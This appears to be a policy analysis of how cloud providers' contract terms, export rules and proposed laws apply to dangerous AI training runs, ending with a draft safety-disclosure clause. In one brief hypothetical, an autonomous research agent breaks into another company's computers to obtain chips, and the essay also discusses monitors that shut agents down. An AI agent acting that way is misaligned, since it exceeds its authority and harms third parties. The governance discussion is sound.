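No provider is known to have stopped a training run because the model would be dangerous, but a provider's terms might still allow it to. Four hypothetical developers can serve as a test. One trains a model that can design viruses, another trains a model that hacks into computers by itself, a third trains an enormous model without any safety tests, and the fourth lets AI agents run its research almost unsupervised. All four rent bare machines on standard terms and use their own software, so the stricter policies for AI services don't bind them.

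All four also obey the law, because a criminal developer would be an easy case. Every provider bans illegal use, and a group training a model to build a biological weapon would break that rule long before the model was finished. Microsoft also prohibits using its services "to assist or encourage anyone" to do anything else its policy bans. A developer that trained a hacking model on Azure for a gang to run elsewhere would therefore violate Microsoft's AUP even if the developer never attacked anyone itself. But a lot of dangerous training may be legal, and so not covered by a ban on illegal use.

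### A model that designs viruses

A biotech company might train a model on virus genomes and laboratory results to design viruses that carry gene therapies into patients' cells. Future AI design tools could also help someone develop more harmful or even novel pathogens, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS.

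The company breaks none of Amazon's or Microsoft's rules for rented machines while it trains the model, because its purpose is medical and the model has hurt nobody. If someone later used the model to make a weapon, both providers' bans on illegal use would apply only if the model was running on their machines.

Google has a more promising clause in its main terms, not its AUP. Under section 3.3 of a mid-2025 version, Google Cloud customers may not use any service for "High Risk Activities", where the use or failure of the service "would reasonably be expected to lead to death", injury or damage. The examples include creating weaponry. Crusoe's clause is very similar, so the start-up that trains a vehicle-spotting model for an army faces much the same weapons rule on either company's machines, though a reader of Google's AUP alone would not expect this. Google may immediately suspend a customer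 who breaks this rule, but its right to review customers' data is for investigating AUP violations, so it may not extend to this clause.

The biotech company could reply that it expects its model to save lives. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that someone will use the model to start an epidemic that kills ten million people. On average, that is

0.001 × 10,000,000 = 10,000 deaths.

Google's clause depends on how likely the harm is, whatever its size, so it is a poor fit for catastrophic risks, many of which are unlikely but enormous. A small chance of causing an epidemic would be an appalling risk to take, but nobody would say they *expected* an epidemic.

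CoreWeave bans content that creates a risk to public safety. This ban fits the virus-design model better because it requires only a risk, but it applies only if model weights count as content. Nebius's ban on harming third parties probably wouldn't apply until the model had harmed someone.

### Weapons and export clauses

AWS's rule against lethal weapons that act without human authorisation or control wouldn't prohibit developing a biological weapon, even if it covered rented machines. Designing a virus isn't performing a lethal function, and a team of people could authorise every step of building the weapon.

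Export clauses look more relevant, because some software licences use them to ban work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons by name. Amazon and Google refer to regulations instead. AWS requires customers to comply with applicable export laws, including the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology. Google prohibits any breach of export laws and excludes materials and activities subject to ITAR, even if the customer has a government licence for them.

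These regulations already restrict work on such weapons, so naming the weapons in the contract would add little legally and would mainly serve to warn tenants who never read the regulations. The bigger problem is that American export rules largely exempt published research. The biotech company could train on thousands of virology papers without a licence, even though the resulting model might be far more useful to a terrorist than any one of the papers.

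### A model that hacks into computers

Suppose a security company trains a model to find holes in computer networks and break in without human help, and plans to sell it to businesses that want to test their own defences. During training, the model practises on a dummy network the company owns.

The GPU clouds have the strictest terms on security research and malware. CoreWeave requires written consent for security research on its machines. Nebius bans creating material that facilitates malware, and this ban could cover an entire training project. Both rules apply from the start of training.

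AWS bans violating the security of any network or computer, but the dummy network's owner has agreed to the attacks. Even so, section 4.1 of AWS's customer agreement lets it suspend a tenant immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the tenant's use "poses a security risk to the Services or any third party". AWS doesn't have to show that the tenant has broken any rule. A half-trained hacking model might well count as such a risk, if AWS knew about it.

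Microsoft's AUP bans attempts to gain unauthorised access to any computer or network, so it would apply once someone used the model against an unwilling target. The equivalent item in Google Cloud's AUP covers only Google's own services and equipment. To apply its AUP to an attack on anyone else, Google would have to treat the attack as illegal activity.

Cloud providers' terms probably cover hacking better than the design of biological viruses because providers have dealt with hijacked machines for decades, and because a model that can hack could be used to attack them too. A model that can design viruses threatens providers no more than it threatens everyone else.

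### A large run with no safety tests

A laboratory could train one of the most capable models in the world on any of these clouds, without testing it for dangerous abilities, and still comply with nearly every clause in the provider's terms.

The possible exception is in Microsoft's Product Terms, where the section headed "High-Risk Use" begins with a warning that the customer "must consider whether its specific use of these technologies is safe". Microsoft's AUP prohibits customers from using its online services where a service failure could lead to death, serious injury or severe damage, unless they follow that section. Read on its own, the warning would require every Azure customer to think about safety, including one that rents bare virtual machines. A laboratory that never considered whether its model might be dangerous would seem to be in breach.

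The rest of the section makes this reading much less plausible, because it deals only with Azure failures. A company that controls a chemical plant's valves through Azure, for example, has to design the system so that an outage doesn't make the plant unreasonably dangerous. Like Anyscale's similar clause, the section doesn't cover harm that a model causes while the machines are working, and an outage would stop the training run. Even on the generous reading, the laboratory only has to "consider" safety, which it could do in a short meeting, and it would not have to show Microsoft any results.

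Google's ban on High Risk Activities may discourage laboratories from testing their models. If a test shows that a model gives very good advice on making nerve gas, Google can use the result as good evidence that harm was foreseeable. A laboratory that never runs the test can say that nobody had reason to expect harm. A court could still ask what a reasonable developer would have expected, but it would have much less evidence.

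### AI research with little human oversight

The last developer has AI agents that propose experiments, write code, launch training runs and decide which model to train next. Two employees read a summary once a week.

The terms make the tenant responsible for what its agents do. AWS holds customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, and CoreWeave does much the same. If an agent broke into another company's computers to get more chips, the laboratory would be in breach even if no employee had wanted this. But the terms don't require anyone to supervise agents that the laboratory runs on rented machines. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google extended several other restrictions, as well as its ban on High Risk Activities, to "AI Agents". This change clarifies which rules the agents must follow but doesn't require a person to watch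 them.

Microsoft would require much more if the laboratory built its agents on one of its AI services. The laboratory would need the human controls over autonomous systems that Microsoft's Code of Conduct requires, controls to warn of failures and fix them, and clear documentation of what the agents can do on their own. The Code's ban on uses that can harm society could plausibly cover all four developers if they weren't renting bare machines.

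The High-Risk Use section might be useful when the laboratory rents its machines. Suppose the laboratory runs a monitoring program on Azure that shuts down agents when they do something dangerous. If an outage could disable the monitor while the agents kept operating physical equipment, a failure of Azure could lead to injury. The section would then require the laboratory to design the system to stay reasonably safe during an outage, perhaps by making the agents stop whenever the monitor does. That requirement is a good rule for automated research, though Microsoft almost certainly didn't write it for that purpose.

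### How the terms apply

The table shows the most relevant clause for each developer and when it would apply, assuming the developer has a lawful purpose and rents bare machines on standard terms.

| Developer | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus-design model | Only at use: illegal activity | Only at use: illegal activity | Possibly during training: High Risk Activities | Possibly during training: content that risks public safety | Probably only at use: harm to third parties |
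| Hacking model | Possibly during training: power to suspend over security risks | Only at use: unauthorised access | Only at use: illegal activity | During training: consent for security research | During training: material that facilitates malware |
| Large run with no safety tests | Not at all | Barely: duty to consider safety | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Automated AI research | Only if the agents break another rule | During training if an outage could make the agents dangerous; otherwise only if they break another rule | Only if the agents break another rule | Only if the agents break another rule | Only if the agents break another rule |

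If a cloud provider's terms apply only when a model is used, the developer can avoid them by downloading the weights on the last day of training and running the model somewhere else.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

In May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" it rented to Anthropic if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Such a right would address catastrophic risk directly. SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, had just rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 GPUs.

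Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that this condition was not in the press release and that it was unclear whether it was in the contract. Later that month, SpaceX described the agreements in its prospectus, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees at first, and either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage doesn't mention a right to take the machines back because of harm. Such a right could still be in the contract, or it could appear only in Musk's post.

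About a week later, Musk described the deal differently again. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reported that he now called it a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back "if compute gets super tight", a commercial reason unrelated to harming humanity.

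SpaceX can stop supplying Anthropic by giving notice for any reason, so a right to reclaim the machines over harm would matter mainly because it might work faster. A developer could finish a large training run during a 90-day notice period. Musk's wording is also about what the AI *does*, so it would be hard to apply to a model that was still in training and had not yet acted on anyone. It makes more sense for finished models, and Anthropic used the new capacity at least partly to run those, since it immediately raised its customers' usage limits.

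The condition would also give Musk worrying power over a competitor. SpaceX trains a rival model, Grok, and Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months before the deal. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg the deal had an 80% chance of still existing in two years. Munster's doubts were mostly about whether Musk would change his mind.

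Musk made a sensible check before renting out the machines. He said he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and that he was impressed. The check was informal, followed no published standard, and was made by someone with a large commercial interest in the answer. Still, any provider could ask similar questions of a customer that wants 220,000 GPUs.

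### Whose models the safety frameworks cover

Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have frontier safety frameworks, which set out how they test highly capable models for dangerous abilities and what safeguards they use. These frameworks are written for the companies' own models, so they do not fill the gaps in the acceptable-use policies for tenants' models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to the advanced models that Microsoft develops, and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set thresholds for models that those companies build.

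Amazon had already made this distinction in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its statement for that year's summit in Britain. Amazon explained that it used methods such as red-teaming to judge whether its own Titan models would help a malicious actor more than internet access would, and concluded that Titan added no such risk. For Bedrock customers, it described automated checks, requests for information and suspension. It promoted AWS's infrastructure for training models but did not offer to evaluate what customers trained on it. It mentioned EC2 only as an example of a service whose abuse people could report.

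There is a reasonable case for limiting the frameworks this way. A company that rents out machines doesn't choose the abilities or users of the models trained on them, as a company does when it releases its own model. If Amazon tested a tenant's model itself, that would also expose the weights to theft, but the tenant could run the tests and send Amazon the results. Amazon's comparison with internet access would work just as well for a model that someone else had trained.

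### Why the terms say so little

The best explanation is probably that few laws hold a cloud provider responsible for a tenant's dangerous model. Google's restrictions are good evidence for this. The section that bans High Risk Activities also restricts certain services that connect calls to the telephone network, American patients' health records, and anything subject to ITAR. These are all heavily regulated areas where a careless customer could cause Google legal trouble. Google has no rule about training a frontier model without testing it.

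Providers also see very little of what happens on rented machines, but this explains the lack of checks better than the lack of rules. Google bans customers' files from containing military technology, even though it can't easily detect that either. A rule that a provider can't monitor still influences honest customers and gives the provider grounds to act if an employee or a journalist reveals a violation.

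Fear of liability may make providers reluctant to learn more. At present, their contracts pass much of the cost of a disaster on to the customer, and the clauses that do so show that the providers' lawyers have considered projects that kill people. AWS customers must cover AWS's losses from third-party claims over their use of the services, with no cap. Under Microsoft's High-Risk Use section, the customer has to pay even if the victims claim that Microsoft was negligent.

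A provider that required safety tests might be in a worse legal position than one that didn't, because victims could ask why it had ignored an alarming result. For customers in the European Union, the AWS indemnity doesn't cover losses caused by AWS's own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If AWS had read a report that a model could cause an epidemic and done nothing, it might have to pay for some of the damage itself. AWS therefore has a legal reason not to ask for such reports.

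Some providers also own stakes in their largest AI customers. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic, so a rule that delayed Anthropic's training would hurt both Amazon's cloud business and its investment. This could explain leniency towards a few large developers, but they usually negotiate their own contracts. It doesn't explain why the standard terms, which also apply to start-ups in which Amazon owns nothing, don't address catastrophic risk. Amazon's reported warning to officials about Anthropic's models also suggests that owning a stake doesn't always stop a provider from raising concerns.

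### Are general clauses enough?

A provider could argue that it doesn't need a clause on catastrophic risk because its existing termination rights are enough. AWS and Google Cloud can both end a standard contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. AWS may also terminate immediately to comply with "the law or requests of governmental entities". A request is much less formal than a court order, so a worried official might be able to get a training run stopped with a phone call. CoreWeave, by contrast, would need a far more formal demand before it could suspend OpenAI.

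This reply is largely right that AWS has the power to act. Under its standard terms, AWS could find a way to remove almost any tenant it considered dangerous. But it would first need a reason for concern, and its general clauses don't require tenants to disclose anything that would give it one. With a specific rule, developers would also know what the provider expects before they start training.

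Another argument is that developers are better judges of their own models than cloud companies are. They know what data they used and can run tests, while a cloud company may not employ anyone who understands virology. This is a good reason not to let cloud companies decide which models are too dangerous to train. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer that runs no tests, because that developer hasn't judged its model. Developers that run tests may interpret the results generously if a competitor is about to release something better.

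A provider could require developers to take precautions without judging the models itself. Microsoft's High-Risk Use section already does roughly this. It allows dangerous projects if the customer designs them to a standard that is "reasonable, appropriate, and legal". It also applies whenever a failure *could* cause death, however unlikely that is, so it avoids the problem with Google's word "expected". Its main defect is that it covers only failures of Microsoft's service, while Google's clause also covers use.

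A clause that combined Microsoft's "could" with Google's "use or failure" would probably apply to all four developers during training. It would be extremely broad, but a developer could comply by taking reasonable precautions. For a very large model, these would surely include testing, though the provider would still have to ask for the results.

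## Laws and proposals that would give providers duties over training

A cloud provider that requires safety precautions could lose tenants to one that doesn't, so getting every provider to require precautions may take a law. Governments have tried several times to give cloud companies duties over AI training, but most attempts have failed. The main American rule now in force depends on who owns the tenant, regardless of what the tenant is training.

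### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments regulate AI developers partly through cloud providers, much as they already use banks against money laundering and airlines for aviation security. A bank has to verify its customers' identities, keep records and act on suspicious payments. Heim and colleagues think a provider could similarly serve as a securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. Each role would need its own contract terms.

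| Role | What the provider would do | Contract term it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights and data from theft | Provider meets a stated security standard and reports break-ins; tenant controls its own passwords and staff access |
| Record keeper | Keep records of who used how much computing | Tenant agrees that the provider may keep these records for a fixed period and give them to a regulator on lawful request |
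| Verifier | Check the tenant's identity and what it says about its work | Tenant declares large training runs in advance, answers questions and lets the provider compare its answers with usage data |
| Enforcer | Refuse, slow or stop work that breaks the rules | Provider may withhold machines until the tenant proves it has met its legal duties, and may limit or pause a run |

Most click-through terms already cover the enforcer's role much better than the verifier's, while OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave would rule out most enforcement.

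Heim and colleagues describe a scheme in which a provider could refer a tenant to a regulator if its usage records contradicted the tenant's declaration. If the law required developers to report large training runs, the provider could also refuse to supply the chips until the tenant proved it had notified the government. Where a full suspension would be excessive, the provider could slow the work, reduce the number of machines or stop a single workload.

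Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider that finds a discrepancy could report it and leave a regulator to decide whether to stop the training run. A regulator could also order a stop based on intelligence the provider has never seen. This would answer part of Roberts's objection to Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks, since the company would no longer both investigate a customer and decide what to do about it.

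### The American identification rule

In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. Under its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, providers would collect identifying information about all customers but verify only the foreign ones. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*, the duty would extend to foreign resellers, and the government could impose "special measures" to restrict malicious users' access.

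The Commerce Department's proposed rule would also have required providers to determine whether foreign entities were using American data centres to train AI models, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024). Providers would then have had to report known cases in which the model could help with malicious cyber activity, such as social engineering or denial-of-service attacks, according to the National Law Review. A foreign company training a hacking model on EC2 might well have triggered a report, but an American company training the same model would not have. A model for designing biological viruses would have fallen outside the rule unless it could also help hackers.

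i2Coalition, the internet infrastructure industry's trade group, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their models. Providers would then not have to inspect customers' files, but only an honest customer would certify that its model was dangerous.

The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and it doesn't appear to have done so since. The duty to report training came from that order, but the identification duty came from one Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could probably still finalise that part of the rule.

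A second Biden-era rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, controlled exports of some model weights as well as chips. A provider that risked aiding a violation was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

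### California and the European Union

California's SB 1047 would have imposed the most direct duties on providers. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered operators of very large computing clusters, and their duties would have begun when a customer used enough computing to train a model above the bill's threshold, initially 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

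The operator would have had to identify the customer, find out how it was paying and what it wanted the machines for, and assess whether it intended to train such a model. If the customer came back for another run of that size, the operator would have had to check the answers again. The operator would also have had to keep its records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request.

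The bill also required operators to be able to promptly shut down all the machines a customer was using to train or run models, but it did not say when they should do so. An operator with a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI could have met this requirement and still breached the contract by shutting down the customer's machines, unless the authorities had ordered the shutdown.

Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by size and cost, regardless of their use. In 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It imposes no duties on companies that rent out computing clusters.

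The European Union also puts its duties over training on the developer. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10^25 operations. The Act doesn't require the cloud provider to check that the notice was sent, although a provider could easily ask for a copy. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, does name cloud and data-centre companies. It requires them to manage risks to their own systems and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours, which roughly matches the securer's role. The directive would probably apply if a thief copied a tenant's weights by breaking into the provider's network, but it wouldn't apply if the tenant trained a dangerous model and nobody broke in.

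### The export rule of November 2026

American export rules long restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took the view in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley.

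The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It still regulates the chips rather than remote access to them. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power, directly or indirectly, to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

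The rule also applies if the data centre's use changes later, so an operator that bought its chips for Japanese customers needs a licence before it starts supplying significant computing power to Chinese ones. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly its maximum speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

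12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 760 of them can do about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in 60 days. That is about a sixtieth of the threshold in Biden's order and in SB 1047, so the export rule covers much smaller customers than the order or the bill would have.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work as one system. It also appears to cover all the Chinese customers combined. If one rents 500 H100s and another rents 400, each is below the limit, but the operator is above it. Neither customer could know this, so the operator can't rely on customers' promises that they are within the law.

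### How the rule becomes a contract clause

The rule binds the companies that handle the chips. To comply, they will need promises from their customers. The manufacturer or reseller will want to know whom the data centre serves, and the data centre will want to know who owns its tenants. Morrison Foerster advises cloud and data-centre companies to review their contracts and their checks on customers.

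A general duty to obey export laws, like the one in AWS's agreement, doesn't give a provider this information. A more useful clause would require the tenant to

- state where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters;
- tell the provider before a change of ownership takes effect;
- get the same promises from anyone to whom it resells the computing power;
- accept suspension if the provider would otherwise need a licence it doesn't have.

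The third promise matters because the rule covers indirect access. If a Japanese cloud rents chips to a Singaporean reseller, which rents them to a start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen, the cloud may never have heard of the start-up.

The provider can't avoid the rule by not asking. In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and the authorities may infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. This is a big improvement on most acceptable-use policies, which let a provider remain ignorant of what a large customer is doing. A rule on dangerous training could use export law's definition of knowledge.

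The rule requires providers to know very little about the training itself, though. The bureau justifies it partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, but a Chinese company needs a licensed data centre even to train a harmless translation model, while a Swiss company can train a virus-design model without one. The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. A provider that relies on it needs some evidence that its tenant is running a recommender system, so it has a legal reason to ask what the machines are for.

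The rule applies only to chips that leave the United States, so a Chinese company that rents machines in Virginia seems to fall outside it. The identification rule of 2024 would have covered that customer. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let the bureau control remote access, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

### A clause on dangerous training

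The export clause could serve as a model for one on dangerous training, because it makes the tenant disclose specific facts and gives the provider a specific remedy. Such a clause might say:

1. The tenant tells the provider before starting any training run that it expects to exceed 10^25 operations, or 10^23 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. It counts computing on all the machines it owns or rents, wherever they are.
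2. At least 14 days before the run, the tenant gives a safety document to an independent reviewer whom both companies accept. The document names the dangerous abilities the model might gain, the tests the tenant will run during training, and the results that would make it stop. The reviewer tells the provider whether the document is complete.
3. The tenant tells the reviewer and the provider within 72 hours if someone steals the weights, if the model or an AI agent gains access to computers it shouldn't, or if a test produces one of the results that would make the tenant stop.
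4. The provider may pause the run for up to seven days if the tenant hasn't supplied the document, if its usage plainly contradicts its declaration, or if the reviewer confirms that the tenant has continued after a result that should have made it stop.

During a pause, the provider would first let the tenant save a checkpoint, then stop the chips and block downloads of the weights. If the reviewer found the pause unjustified, the tenant would owe no fees for it.

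The EU set the threshold of 10^25. The American figure of 10^26 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to get much more capability from the same amount of computing. Biden's order set the lower threshold for biological data. Both numbers would need regular revision.

The table applies the clause to four developers, with the same chip speed as before and a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

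| Developer | Chips and time | Operations | Rent | Does the clause apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up training a chatbot | 64 for 30 days | 7 × 10^22 | $92,000 | No |
| Biotech company training a virus-design model | 256 for 30 days | 3 × 10^23 | $370,000 | Yes, because of its data |
| Security company training a hacking model | 256 for 30 days | 3 × 10^23 | $370,000 | No |
| Frontier laboratory | 48,000 for 60 days | 10^26 | $138 million | Yes |

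The chatbot start-up doesn't have to do anything, which is appropriate. The biotech company must consider misuse before it trains a model and document decisions such as whether to leave out data on viruses that infect humans and who will have access to the finished model. The reviewer reads that record, so the provider doesn't need to employ a virologist.

A size threshold has a serious gap because it would miss the hacking model. A security company can start with someone else's published weights and add the dangerous skills with relatively little computing. Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would cover that model, but also a huge number of harmless projects. A separate rule based on purpose, like CoreWeave's requirement of consent for security research, would work better, though a provider would depend on the company to describe its purpose honestly.

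The frontier laboratory would have little trouble with the document, since the largest developers already write safety frameworks. But its lawyers would object to the fourth paragraph, because a pause would idle $2.3 million worth of chips a day, and a laboratory racing a competitor might care even more about the lost week. The laboratory would probably ask the provider to delete the paragraph, and OpenAI's contract suggests it would succeed. The paragraph would then bind the biotech company but not the laboratory, unless a law prevented providers and customers from negotiating it away.

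### Objections to the clause

A developer that dislikes the clause can rent from a provider that doesn't use it. McColo's customers moved to other hosts, and Parler was back online within weeks. Moving would be harder for a frontier laboratory, since few companies can supply 48,000 connected chips and most of those companies have sold their capacity well in advance. But the laboratory could choose a different provider for its next run, and the EU's Data Act makes switching easier by limiting notice periods and, from January 2027, banning switching charges. A provider that adopted the clause alone would therefore probably lose business and prevent little dangerous training.

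A law could apply the same rule to every provider in a country and to developers that own their data centres, which aren't bound by rental contracts. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't be able to escape the rule by calling its computing "internal". They also want providers to keep records in a common format so that developers can't hide a large run by dividing it among several clouds. A national law may not reach providers in other countries, but American export controls could help because their conditions still apply to chips after they are sent abroad. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register already makes some licences for exports to China depend on the recipient using know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The United States could in principle add a duty about safety documents to its export conditions for chips, though foreign governments would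 resent it and buyers would have another reason to look for chips made elsewhere.

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX all build models that compete with their tenants', so they could badly misuse a right to pause a tenant's run. Heim and colleagues expect their proposals to have a limited effect on competition because they would apply only to very large workloads, but the customers with those workloads are exactly the ones that compete with the providers. The independent reviewer is a better safeguard. Under the clause, the provider can't decide that a rival's model is too dangerous. It can act alone only on a missing document or a plain contradiction in the usage records, and it loses the rent if a pause is unjustified.

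Developers would also worry that a competitor could learn a good deal about a model from a list of the tests the laboratory plans to run and the abilities it expects to find. The clause keeps that list from the provider, which learns only the size and timing of the run and could infer most of that from the order for chips. But the reviewer would hold plans from several laboratories, which would make it an obvious target for spies. It should never receive weights or code, and it should delete the documents when it no longer needs them. Some risk of a leak would remain, but it seems worth accepting for a short document about a model that could cause mass casualties.

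The cost to small developers is hard to reduce without exempting risky models. Suppose a safety document and its review cost $200,000. That would add less than 2% to the costs of a developer that just reaches 10^25 operations and pays about $14 million for its chips. It would more than double the costs of a biology start-up that just reaches 10^23 and pays about $140,000. Heim and colleagues would waive safety rules for customers that use little computing, but a general waiver would also exempt the virus-design model.

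A narrower exemption would work better. Most models trained on biological sequences have nothing to do with epidemics. A company that trains on wheat genomes, for example, could sign a one-page statement that its data includes no viruses that infect people or animals. The few companies that can't sign it could use a standard form and a reviewer paid for by the government or by a fee on the largest training runs. The provider couldn't check the statement without opening the company's files, but a false statement would put the company in breach from the first day of training, and an employee who knew would have a specific violation to report.
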